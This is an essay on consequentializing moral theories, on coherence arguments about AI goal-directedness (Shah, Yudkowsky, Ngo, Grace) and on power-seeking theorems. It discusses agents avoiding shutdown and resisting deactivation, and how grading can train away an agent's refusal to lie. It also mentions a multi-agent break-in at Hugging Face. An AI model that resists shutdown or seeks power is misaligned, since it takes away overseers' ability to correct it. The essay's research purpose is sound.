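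### Running the recipe in reverse

Hurley shows how to "deontologize" a consequentialist theory. The recast theory counts whatever made an outcome better in the original as a reason for acting, and it requires people to perform the best action, meaning the one that the reasons decisively support. Rational egoism, for instance, requires each person to bring about the outcome that is best for her. The recast version requires her to perform the best action, but the only good reasons for acting concern what she will get out of it, so the verdicts stay the same.

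Hurley uses this to question the Compelling Idea, that you may always do what is best. "Best" could describe the action or the outcome. Almost everybody accepts the idea when it is about actions, and he suspects that much of its appeal comes from this reading. Consequentialists need it to be about outcomes, and deontologists reject that reading. Constraints also look less odd when we talk about actions. If murder is mainly a bad thing to happen, it seems fussy to care so much about whether one is the murderer, but if it is a bad thing to do, each of us has a reason not to do it.

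A consequentialist could complain that "do what the reasons support" is nearly empty. Hurley admits that it is thin but considers this an advantage, because a framework for comparing theories shouldn't favor any of them. That seems right, but then deontologizing is not an argument for deontology. Dreier could accept everything Hurley says about deontologizing, since he already thinks either notation is adequate.

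### Muñoz: what makes consequentialism compelling

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, grants that the Compelling Idea may be compelling but argues that recasting removes what makes it so. In the Footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a bridge into its path. Pushing has better results, since one person dies instead of five, so anyone who wants to forbid it on consequentialist grounds has to find something bad in the act itself.

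According to Muñoz, people think that the best outcome settles what we may do because they picture action only as a way of producing outcomes. On that picture, only a bad outcome could make an act wrong. But the picture doesn't fit everything we do. Keeping a promise is a response to having made one, and if some acts are responses, then "I promised" may be a reason against the act with the best outcome. Similarly, if a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you may have a reason to get yourself hypnotized, but no reason to think that it's true.

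One could reply that pushing the man also produces a world in which you have killed somebody. Muñoz answers that the worlds differ in this way only if the acts already do. He imagines a villain who can make people vanish. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and the villain saves them by making a sixth person vanish. In another, all six are about to vanish, and the villain can save either the five or the one and saves the five. The results are the same, but the villain kills someone only in the first case. If acts were only ways of producing results, the two acts would be the same, and one couldn't be worse than the other.

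The cases have different pasts, since in the first the sixth person was in no danger until the villain acted. But if that difference makes the act wrong, then a fact about the past bears directly on whether the act is permissible, as deontologists have always said. This is a strong objection to anyone who recasts a theory because it seems that only outcomes could matter. As Muñoz intends, the objection does not apply to Dreier, and Muñoz allows that someone might find a different argument for recasting.

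### Whether a ranking can explain a verdict

If the ranking comes from the verdicts, it is hard to see how it could explain them. Suppose it is wrong for Abe to break his promise because the outcome in which he breaks it ranks lower. That outcome ranks lower because the recipe puts the outcomes of wrong acts below those of permitted ones. Hurley calls such a ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel".

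Portmore agrees that, with this procedure, we may be able to learn that one outcome ranks below another only by first knowing which act is wrong. But as Hurley notes, how we learn about something is a separate question from what explains it. A doctor may discover an infection only through the fever it explains. The problem for the recast theory is that an infection is more than the cause of this fever, whereas the procedure gives the ranking no content besides the verdicts about acts.

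Portmore therefore starts with judgments about what someone ought to prefer as well as what she ought to do, and revises the two until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a theory on which it is morally better for me to turn my daughter in to the police, although it seems that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. The simple recipe would just rank turning her in higher. Under Portmore's procedure, I have to give up either the moral verdict or the judgment about preferences. Because the resulting ranking can conflict with a verdict, it can also support one, but the procedure no longer guarantees every plausible theory a ranking that matches its verdicts. Portmore accepts this because he wants to improve on the original theory rather than reproduce it exactly.

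Portmore may still have the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that if we think broken promises are bad, we should think so only because breaking them is wrong. Christopher Howard gives a newer version of this objection in "Consequentialists Must Kill" (2021). Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason to refuse is that you mustn't use your victim as a mere means. Howard says Portmore has to cite your preference for keeping your own hands clean instead, which seems self-indulgent.

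In a reply published online in 2022, Portmore argues that the preference comes from the victim's value. You owe her respect, so you ought to prefer not to use her. The outcome in which you don't use her therefore ranks higher, which makes killing her wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence. But the explanation relies mostly on respect, and a Kantian could conclude directly from respect that killing her is wrong, without ranking outcomes.

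In "The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?" (2022), Hurley counts a recasting as successful only if it produces a substantive version of consequentialism and gives the same verdicts as the original theory. He challenges the claim, which even critics had usually granted, that every plausible theory can be successfully recast.

### Whether it can predict a new one

A ranking built from a list of verdicts can add to the list only if the list is incomplete, and then only a little. If a theory requires saving a stranger's life over keeping a lunch date, and keeping the lunch date over seeing a film, then any single ranking that fits these verdicts will put saving the stranger above seeing the film. But that prediction comes from assuming that the verdicts fit one ranking, which is Brown's consistency requirement, and we could make it without knowing what the ranking is about.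 We also can't make it if outcomes include which alternatives were available, as they did for the tactful agent.

A moral theory's ranking of outcomes doesn't settle which risks are worth taking. Suppose a theory ranks informing someone above saying nothing, and saying nothing above misleading them. The utilities 1, 0 and −1 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0 and −1,000. Suppose also that a witness's testimony has a 10% chance of misleading the jury and will otherwise inform it. With the first set of utilities, testifying has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she should testify. With the second, the expected utility is 0.9 − 100 = −99.1, so she should keep quiet. To choose between the two sets, we need to know why misleading people is bad according to the theory. If it is bad because false beliefs cause harm, the utility should depend on how much harm they cause. If it is bad because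 deceiving someone is disrespectful, an honest mistake may not lower the utility at all.

### Recording what matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose a way to write down a moral theory along with some of its reasons. They specify which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its properties that matter weigh at least as much as those of every alternative.

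Dietrich and List show what this adds with a case inspired by Larry Temkin. Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one, and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. No single ranking of the three options fits these choices. Dietrich and List suppose that the options produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare respectively, and that it also matters whether an option is disrespectful. An option is disrespectful if some alternative would spare somebody a far greater loss than anyone would suffer if that alternative were chosen. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when curing the one is possible. If disrespectful options rank below all others, and welfare decides the rest, the three verdicts follow.

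We could also have made the verdicts fit by treating "helping the billions when we could have saved a life" as a separate outcome and ranking it low, but that would give no guidance about other cases. The disrespect property does give guidance, because it also rules out leaving somebody to die to spare any number of people a mild headache.

The framework can also distinguish theories that give the same verdicts about what to do. Egoism, for example, has at least two versions. On one, what matters depends on who is choosing: Ann's welfare when Ann is, and Ben's when Ben is. On the other, the same thing always matters, which is the welfare of whoever is choosing. Both versions give the same verdicts about what Ann and Ben should do. Dietrich and List prove that for any theory they can represent on which different properties matter in different situations, there is another with the same verdicts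 on which the same properties always matter. So a person's verdicts alone can't show which kind of theory they hold.

Wolfgang Schwarz describes Dietrich and List's approach as essentially a rebranded and somewhat more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, which scores options on several features and combines the scores. The approach is also open to the charge of gimmickry, because if "being this option in this situation" counts as a property, we can represent any set of verdicts by stipulating that the property of each permitted option outweighs the rest. Dietrich and List acknowledge this, and conclude that we have to decide beforehand which properties could plausibly matter because we can't infer this from the verdicts.

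### What carries over

If a recast theory shares only its verdicts with the original, then whatever we can prove from the verdicts holds for both. For instance, if one always leaves a person a permissible option, so does the other. Arguments about what someone cares about don't carry over. A person who wants there to be fewer broken promises has a reason to remind Bert and Carl about theirs. Abe may have no such reason, even though a ranking of outcomes fits everything he is permitted to do.

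The reasons behind a theory also affect what its followers would do if they changed their minds about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a utilitarian with a theological voluntarist who believes that God, being perfectly good, wills us to maximize happiness. The two agree about every act. But if both came to believe that God wants us to torture children for fun, only the voluntarist would have to conclude that torture is right.

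## Utility functions over histories that fit any behavior

The consequentializing recipe starts from a theory's verdicts, but it works equally well from a list of what an agent would do in every situation, even if the agent has no moral theory or goals. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used this fact to argue against an inference he thought people in AI safety were drawing. According to that inference, an agent much smarter than us could spot any inconsistency in its choices that we could, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer. Many people agree that expected utility maximizers are dangerous, so it seems that any agent much smarter than us is probably dangerous.

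Shah replied that every agent looks like an expected utility maximizer, including a robot that only twitches.

### The policy-matching function

Suppose we know an agent's entire policy. For each partial history *h* and act *a*, Shah defines

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes act *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum over all steps. The histories are action-observation histories, which record what the agent does and what it observes.

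The agent's policy maximizes this total. Suppose the history will last *T* steps. Each step adds at most 1, so no policy can total more than *T*. The agent's own policy totals exactly *T*, because at every step the agent does what that policy prescribes, whatever has happened so far. Any other policy totals *T* minus the number of times it departs from the agent's. If chance plays a part and another policy departs 0.3 times on average, its expected utility is *T* − 0.3.

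The proof uses no facts about how the world responds to the agent's acts. The policy gets a total of *T* whether the agent's beliefs about the world are right, wrong or missing. That is strange for a maximizer, since an agent trying to bring something about usually has to know what its acts will cause.

Shah's first example is a robot that constantly twitches. In the comments on his post, he settled on a random number generator wired to motors. Suppose the robot can jerk left, jerk right or stay still, and over four steps the generator's outputs correspond to left, left, still and right. If we treat each output as an observation, the robot's policy is to make the movement that matches the latest output. A utility function that gives one point for each matching movement gives this robot 4 points, and would give 3 to a robot that failed to match one output. Over ten steps there are 3¹⁰, or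 59,049, possible sequences of movements, and for each we can write a utility function that only that sequence maximizes.

Shah gives two other examples. One agent always chooses the act whose name starts with the letter "A". The other follows a policy that assigns a randomly chosen act to every possible history. He doesn't think any of these agents is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and he sees no particular way to exploit them.

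One could object that none of these agents is intelligent. Shah answers that an agent might contain a model of the world accurate enough for us to read predictions from, and still twitch without consulting it. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent. But an argument that relies on this assumes something about the people who build agents, so it no longer starts from intelligence alone.

One commenter, who had used the same construction in an earlier paper, objected that a random policy over histories amounts to a lookup table with a separate random entry for each history, which would be too large to store. If a robot gets one of ten sensor readings at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of a hundred readings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The agents we actually build will therefore be simpler and, the commenter thought, closer to caring about states.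 Shah replied that the twitching robot is easy to build, since the generator produces each number when the robot needs it. He agreed with the broader point insofar as it concerns what is efficient to build, which he treats as a separate argument.

### When an episode can end early

The proof assumes that every history has the same length. If the agent's actions affect how long the history lasts, some other policy can score higher.

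Suppose the twitching robot is on a table for ten steps. At step 3 its policy has it jerk left, which takes it over the edge and breaks it, so following the policy scores 3. If it instead stayed still at step 3, followed the policy from then on and never went over the edge, it would get 2 for the first two steps, 0 for the third and 7 for the rest, for a total of 9. So the robot's policy doesn't maximize the function that we built to match it.

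The commenter who raised the physical objection also corrected the utility function by giving 0 to the step where the agent first departs from its policy and to every later step. Staying still at step 3 then scores only 2. In general, an agent that has followed its policy at every step before *t* has *t* − 1 points. It will get at least *t* if it follows the policy again, but will stay at *t* − 1 forever if it departs. Following the policy is therefore better however long either history lasts.

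The correction has a side effect. After one departure every act scores 0, so all policies tie from there on, and the function no longer singles out what the agent would do after a slip. Charging for departures avoids this. If an act that matches the policy scores 0 and any other act scores −1, the policy totals 0 in a history of any length, and no policy can total more. (Counting the agent's own lies and putting a minus sign in front has the same form.)

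Shah replied that he had assumed histories never end, in which case either version works. An endless sum of ones is infinite, so we would have to discount later steps. If each step counts for *r* times as much as the one before, with *r* below 1, following the policy gives a total of 1/(1 − *r*), and any departure lowers it.

The length of the history matters for the argument about power. Under the uncorrected function, each further step in operation is worth a point, so an agent that maximized it would keep away from the edge of the table. The robot falls off, so the function doesn't fit its behavior. Another commenter worried that a robot trying to twitch as much as possible might gather resources to keep itself from breaking down. Shah agreed that such a robot, if superintelligent, would be a threat, but his robot isn't trying to twitch more. If it breaks, the function that fits its behavior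 assigned a 1 to breaking at exactly that moment.

### Three fruits and a money pump

Shah later read Dreier's *Rational Preference* (1996) and reported that it contains basically all the technical content of his post. Dreier arrived at it by asking what it would take to show that someone's preferences are cyclic.

Suppose a woman will pay a cent to swap an apple for a cherry, a cent to swap a cherry for a banana, and a cent to swap a banana for an apple. She starts with an apple, makes all three trades, and ends up with an apple and three cents less. This is a money pump, like Omohundro's drive around three cities. If she cares only about which fruit she holds and how much money she has, no utility function fits these trades. But we can describe what she holds in more detail.

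| | Coarse description | Fine description | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | an apple | an apple, before any trade | 0 |
| After one trade | a cherry, 1 cent poorer | a cherry that replaced an apple | 1 |
| After two trades | a banana, 2 cents poorer | a banana that replaced that cherry | 2 |
| After three trades | an apple, 3 cents poorer | an apple, after going all the way round | 3 |

Each trade now takes her to an outcome with higher utility, even counting the cents she pays. Having the apple at the end is a different outcome from having it at the start, so her preferences don't form a cycle. Perhaps she enjoys trading fruit and is willing to pay three cents to spend an afternoon doing it.

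Spreading the choices over separate occasions doesn't show that her preferences are intransitive. If she picks X over Y on one day, Y over Z on another and Z over X on a third, the Y she turned down isn't quite the Y she later accepted, because they came at different times and probably differed in other ways too. Dreier concludes that there is "no way that anyone could reveal intransitive preferences through her behavior." The apparent inconsistency of the tactful agent, which preferred a plain answer only when a brutal one was available, disappeared in the same way once outcomes included the menu.

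Dreier considers this a serious problem, because if we can always divide outcomes more finely, the axioms of decision theory become trivial. His solution is to ask the person. If the woman says that getting an apple is the same outcome to her each time, then her preferences really are inconsistent. Shah remarks that Dreier is more or less conceding that behavior alone can't show the inconsistency. With an AI, we would also need some reason to believe its answer.

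How much the axioms rule out therefore depends on what we use them for. Dreier notes that someone who wants to predict a corporation's behavior might interpret "utility" as money profit, which would make decision theory an empirical theory. Under that interpretation, the fruit trader is making a mistake because she loses three cents. When we instead let her choices determine what utility is, Dreier thinks "maximize your expected utility" is misleading advice, because it suggests that we could identify the quantity to maximize independently of those choices. She is already maximizing expected utility if she obeys the axioms, and has no utility function to maximize if she doesn't.

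### What the axioms still exclude

In the best-known version of the expected utility theorem, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad, as the absolute ban on lying does. Independence requires that if the agent prefers one option to another, it still does when we mix both with the same chance of a third option.

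Two of these axioms concern lotteries, so they place no constraint on an agent in a world without chance. Shah uses this to argue that the danger from AI can't come from the theorem. If powerful AI is dangerous in our world, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it can predict exactly what will happen. But in that world the theorem implies little more than that the AI's ranking of outcomes is transitive, and nobody thinks transitivity alone could lead a machine to take over.

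With lotteries the axioms exclude more. Consider the Allais paradox, a pair of choices on which people reliably violate independence:

- A certain $1 million, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If *u*(5), *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing, the first choice requires 0.11*u*(1) to be greater than 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. So no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

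A person who gambled away a certain million and got nothing may feel much worse than someone who got nothing from a long shot. If we count these as two different outcomes and assign the first a low enough utility, both of the usual choices in the Allais paradox maximize expected utility. Distinguishing outcomes this finely removes violations of the independence axiom, just as it removes preference cycles.

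Shah suggests treating the theorem as a compact way to describe choices. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 outcomes, and if the agent's preferences are transitive, one ordered list captures its preference for every pair. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent obeys the axioms, 100 numbers determine its preferences among all of them. The axioms allow any 100 numbers.

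In a later discussion, a critic told Shah that it is "wildly misleading" to claim that all behavior can be rationalized as maximizing expected utility. The critic argued that in practice we can often work out what a system would have done in situations that never arose, and then the claim isn't so trivial. Shah's agreement is puzzling at first, because a policy already covers situations that never arise, and the policy-matching function fits the behavior in those situations too.

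Choices can be inconsistent only if the same outcome can turn up in more than one situation. A software agent is easy to reset, so we could run three copies from the same starting point and offer the first an apple or a banana, the second a banana or a cherry, and the third a cherry or an apple. No copy is older than the others or remembers a previous trade. If they choose the apple, the banana and the cherry, their choices look like a real cycle. But the policy-matching function still fits, because it treats "a banana when the alternative was a cherry" as a separate outcome. The choices are inconsistent only if we have already decided that the menu isn't part of the outcome.

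For many particular systems, that decision is easy. The critic expected coherence theorems to have substantial implications even for a bacterium swimming in search of food, because it has limited resources and has to use them efficiently. Shah also agreed with this. He objected to arguments that try to show a system is dangerous because it is intelligent, without assuming anything about its resources or what it wants.

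### Yudkowsky's argument and Ngo's two readings

Shah was attacking an argument by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that violations of the coherence conditions correspond to dominated behavior, meaning behavior that does worse than some available alternative whatever happens. When the better alternative takes little compute to find, a strong and general enough optimization process should eliminate the dominated behavior. So, other things equal, we shouldn't expect to be able to predict any incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent.

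This is more cautious than the claim that every intelligent agent maximizes expected utility, and Yudkowsky allowed that a powerful agent might not be optimized enough for the argument to apply. One reviewer of Shah's post thought Yudkowsky meant only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it has to be an expected utility maximizer. Shah's twitching robot is no objection to that claim, but on that reading coherence doesn't explain why the agent has goals in the first place.

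*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) examines what it could mean for an agent that acts over time to "appear coherent". The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment, between lotteries whose odds it knows, and most of these choices never come up. Yudkowsky's claim, however, is about the behavior we would observe over a long period from an agent with imperfect information. Ngo considers two ways to extend the definition of coherence.

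If preferences can be about whole trajectories, any sequence of actions fits some preference, so no sequence is incoherent. Yudkowsky's example of incoherence is a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. But this traveler may just prefer trajectories that go in a circle.

On the other, preferences are about states, and the traveler has wasted $150. This definition gets Yudkowsky's example right, but Ngo thinks it excludes goals that people really have, such as writing a book that someone will read every year for the next thousand years. He adds that no coherence theorem requires preferences to be about states. It also has loopholes:

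- An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything at all and still be coherent.
- An agent with strange enough beliefs can also do anything. Perhaps the traveler is convinced that going in a circle will make her rich.
- Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. When the traveler gets back to San Francisco she is older, has new memories, and may be sunburned.

We could close these loopholes by requiring reasonable beliefs, limiting how often an agent may be indifferent, and ignoring differences that people consider unimportant. For example, most of us would call it inconsistent to refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, even though you now remember refusing. But these restrictions come from our judgment rather than from the theorems. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and instead talk about "goal-directedness",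 which is at least openly subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the overall argument.

A commenter gave the best reply to Ngo, proposing a third option. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that an optimization process has shaped. We could therefore group two trajectories together whenever no such process is likely to favor one over the other, and let utility depend only on the group. No developer or selection process is likely to favor one random pattern of twitching in a robot over another, so the two patterns fall in the same group. No utility function can then rank the pattern the robot happened to produce above the other, which rules out the policy-matching function for the robot.

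Ngo answered that this relies on particular facts about what goals to expect, and that coherence doesn't add much to an argument from such facts. The commenter had still shown that Yudkowsky's claim needn't be empty. But the claim's content depends on what the process cares about, so a process that cares about the difference between lying and not lying would leave them in separate groups.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also proposes a criterion from outside the theorem, that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. The twitching robot doesn't meet this criterion. We could predict it with a very short program that prints "twitch" over and over, while a program that models the whole world and picks whatever maximizes the robot's policy-matching function would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program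 does usually meet it, because the easiest way to guess its next move is usually to ask what would help it win.

Shah thought this was a good account of what people mean by goal-directedness but a bad argument that goal-directed systems are dangerous. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptop has a goal, but they don't need to worry that it will take over the world.

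### Grace's argument that coherence is a force

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that any behavior fits some utility function, but thinks people infer too much from this. Coherence could still matter by making some kinds of behavior more likely than others, even if it rules none out.

She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Suppose the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has actual preferences, and they aren't for this elaborate series of twitches. An observer can still write down a utility function that fits everything Alex does. But if Alex can notice that its preferences conflict and can revise them, it has a reason to do so, and its behavior will then change.

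Her more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, which buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. Perhaps Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence, or just enjoys agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and has weighed those two goals differently from one choice to the next, then it has failed by its own standards.

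Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the second car to drive off eventually.

On her account, pressure toward coherence can come from the agent itself, from whoever makes or selects it, or from competition with more coherent agents. She expects this pressure to make agents more goal-directed in most cases. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones than to end up valuing some exact sequence of trades. Because it wastes less, it will also pursue whatever it was already pursuing more forcefully.

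This seems right about agents with preferences like Assistant-Bot's, and it shows why the policy-matching function doesn't settle what to expect. An observer can always write the function down, but it needn't describe anything inside the agent. It is hard to say what is inside. One commenter pointed out that Grace, in a footnote, suggests a preference is something that tends to produce acts favoring some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. This definition is also about behavior, so Shah's argument might apply to it after all.

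The pressure also depends on where the agent starts. Grace says that a creature that consistently pays more for red balls on Tuesdays faces no pressure from within, because it isn't incoherent. Likewise, an agent that consistently cares about not lying has nothing to reform. Grace is also unsure how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't stopped people from making the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. Two weeks after her essay, a summary by AI Impacts similarly described the pressure as more than zero, given some minimal goal-directedness to begin with.

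### Doubts about the theorems, and a boring sense of "utility function"

Shah had assumed that coherence arguments show that advanced agents will look like expected utility maximizers, and objected that this tells us nothing. *There are no coherence theorems*, a February 2023 post, disputes the assumption. It argues that none of the theorems people cite states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, connects four axioms to a utility function and doesn't mention losses. To show that an agent that violates an axiom will lose money, we need a separate argument about trades, like the one about the fruit, and that argument requires assumptions about which trades the agent will accept.

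*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, from August 2024, responds to confusions about coherence arguments with a case where they rule something out. In a world without chance, the agent cares only about the state at some final time. Suppose that from one starting point it ends in state A when it could have reached B, and from another it ends in B when it could have reached A. Then a utility function fits both choices only if it rates A and B equally. This restriction comes from assuming that only the final state matters, which the agent that won't lie would reject.

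In the April 2025 thread on virtue-driven AIs, commenters Manheim and MacDermott argued over whether anything that outputs decisions has a utility function. It does in the "boring sense" that we can always construct a policy-matching function by copying down its decisions.

Both sides were right about the functions they had in mind. The claim that not every policy maximizes a function over states had to be limited to *non-constant* functions because of Ngo's first loophole. A function that assigns the same number to every state fits every policy, including that of the agent that always crosses to the other room.

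### The 2026 exchange

In 2026 Yudkowsky replied to Shah in the comments on the 2018 post. He thought Shah's objection had missed how the argument works. In theory, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will lose three cents trading in a circle. In practice, almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will give lower scores to strategies that go in circles. Natural selection does much the same to organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent could in principle have an infinitely strong preference for histories with circular trades, but training would "crush out" such preferences.

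As evidence, he cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes the break-in as an operation of 1,200 agents. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the argument has to include a reason why it would. The second is that a competent enough agent that cares about outcomes will pursue the usual instrumental goals. Shah's point was only that we need both parts. Training might well be the reason an agent cares about outcomes, and this commenter thought that much of current training does have this effect. But that is a claim about how developers train their systems, and no theorem about rational choice implies it.

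The second commenter also strongly expected, by default, that powerful AIs will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he or she thought that the lack of an airtight proof left an opening that matters for making AI safe, and that Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to assume this focus on outcomes without arguing for it.

Some of the disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" means. A third participant objected that Shah's title is false because the term covers a wide range of arguments, including ones like Yudkowsky's that bring in training, and some of those do lead to goal-directed behavior. The second commenter replied that people have always used the term for the part about consistency, and that the part about training is a different kind of claim. Who is right matters little as long as nobody uses the broad sense to get agreement and the narrow sense to claim a proof.

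They also argued over the example of a pretend stock market in a classroom of teenagers who don't care about ending up with fake money and only want the prices to show their favorite funny numbers. Anyone who did want the money would find easy profits everywhere, so the prices wouldn't look like those of a coherent market. The reply was that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people with more coherent strategies. That reply is good if running out of money removes a trader from the market. It shows that selection by wealth favors people who act as if they want wealth, so it supports Yudkowsky's argument wherever something similar determines which AI systems survive.

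The circular trades and the refusal to lie are both preferences over histories, but training wouldn't necessarily affect them the same way. Each circle of trades loses three cents, so any grader that counts money will mark it down. Refusing to lie lowers the score only when a lie would have raised it. Training will weaken the refusal if the grader counts only completed reports and lying gets more of them done, but will strengthen it if the grader also reads the transcript and deducts enough points for each lie. Yudkowsky's premise was about environments that grade later outcomes, whereas a grader that penalizes the lie itself is also grading what the agent did.

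## How power-seeking theorems count utility functions

Every policy is optimal for some utility function, but most utility functions might still favor the same few acts. If most favored staying switched on, knowing only that an agent maximizes some utility function would be a reason to expect it to stay on. A power-seeking theorem is a proof that most utility functions favor acts of a certain kind. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues proved the theorem that most later ones build on, and they broadened it considerably before publishing the paper in 2021.

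### Six ways to score Pac-Man

In the video game Pac-Man, the player eats things in a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the utilities of these three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six ways to assign them:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
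| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

This version of the example comes from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The six functions are permutations of one another, and four of them favor going right.

This doesn't depend on the particular utilities. If a utility function ranks death first, swapping its values for death and the cherry gives a function that ranks the cherry first, and swapping its values for death and the apple gives one that ranks the apple first. So for each function that favors dying there are two that favor surviving, and no function that favors surviving is counted twice.

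In the 2019 paper, the definition of "most" uses this kind of count. Most reward functions favor one act over another if, for *every* function, at least as many of its permuted variants strictly favor the first act as strictly favor the second. The two counts can be equal. For example, a function that assigns 7 to everything has only one variant, itself, which favors neither act, so both counts are zero.

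To get a probability from the definition, we have to say how likely each variant is. If we draw the three utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, all six orderings are equally likely, and going right is best with probability 2/3.

### Futures that contain copies of other futures

The theorem is about agents that move between states over time. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent adds up the rewards of the states it visits, usually giving later visits less weight. Each policy gives a list of how much time, after discounting, the agent will spend in each state. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. The agent's options are all the lists its policies can produce.

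In one of the paper's examples, an agent at a fork can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two states past its entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one state but must always go back from the other.

Now swap each state on the left with its counterpart on the right. Every future that was available in the left-hand room turns into one that is available in the right-hand room. The right-hand room also has a future with no counterpart, which is staying in the second state forever. In the paper's terms, the right side "contains a copy" of the left side. Whenever a reward function makes going left strictly better, the swapped function makes going right strictly better. So at least as many variants favor going right, and for some reward functions strictly more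 do. (The proof also requires that the agent can't get into either room later by some other route.)

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there. They exclude the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect. This definition is close to the ordinary idea that resources and information give an agent power to achieve its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also starts from that idea. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent hardly discounts the future. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The left-hand room has a power of 7/12, because if the better state is the one that sends the agent back, the agent can be in that state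 only every other step.

An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. The paper gives an environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. So the theorem doesn't follow from the definition of power alone.

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, where only the states an agent ends up in affect its average. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent can't leave it. If there are at least two other states where the agent could settle, most reward functions (in the paper's sense of "most") favor avoiding shutdown. Pac-Man has thousands of these other states. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, but say they haven't proved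 that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### From states to histories

Turner later realized that the proof requires only a finite set of options, each leading to an outcome or a lottery over outcomes, and an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility. So the outcomes can be histories rather than states, which is what a recast goal requires.

His example is an agent that looks at a black-and-white picture through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at step 1, it "dies", and nothing it does afterward changes the picture. If the picture is two pixels by two, the agent can still produce 4⁴⁹ observation histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹, after a different first flip. After the fatal flip, it can produce only one. So for any utility function over observation histories, all but about one in 3 × 10²⁹ of its permuted variants favor surviving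 or are indifferent.

The count is much less lopsided if utility depends on the state the agent ends up in, because there are far fewer final pictures than sequences of pictures. Turner counts 16 final pictures if the agent survives and one if it dies, so he gets 16 out of 17. Every step flips exactly one pixel, so only half of the 16 pictures can appear at the last step. The ratio should therefore be 8 out of 9, though his point doesn't depend on this.

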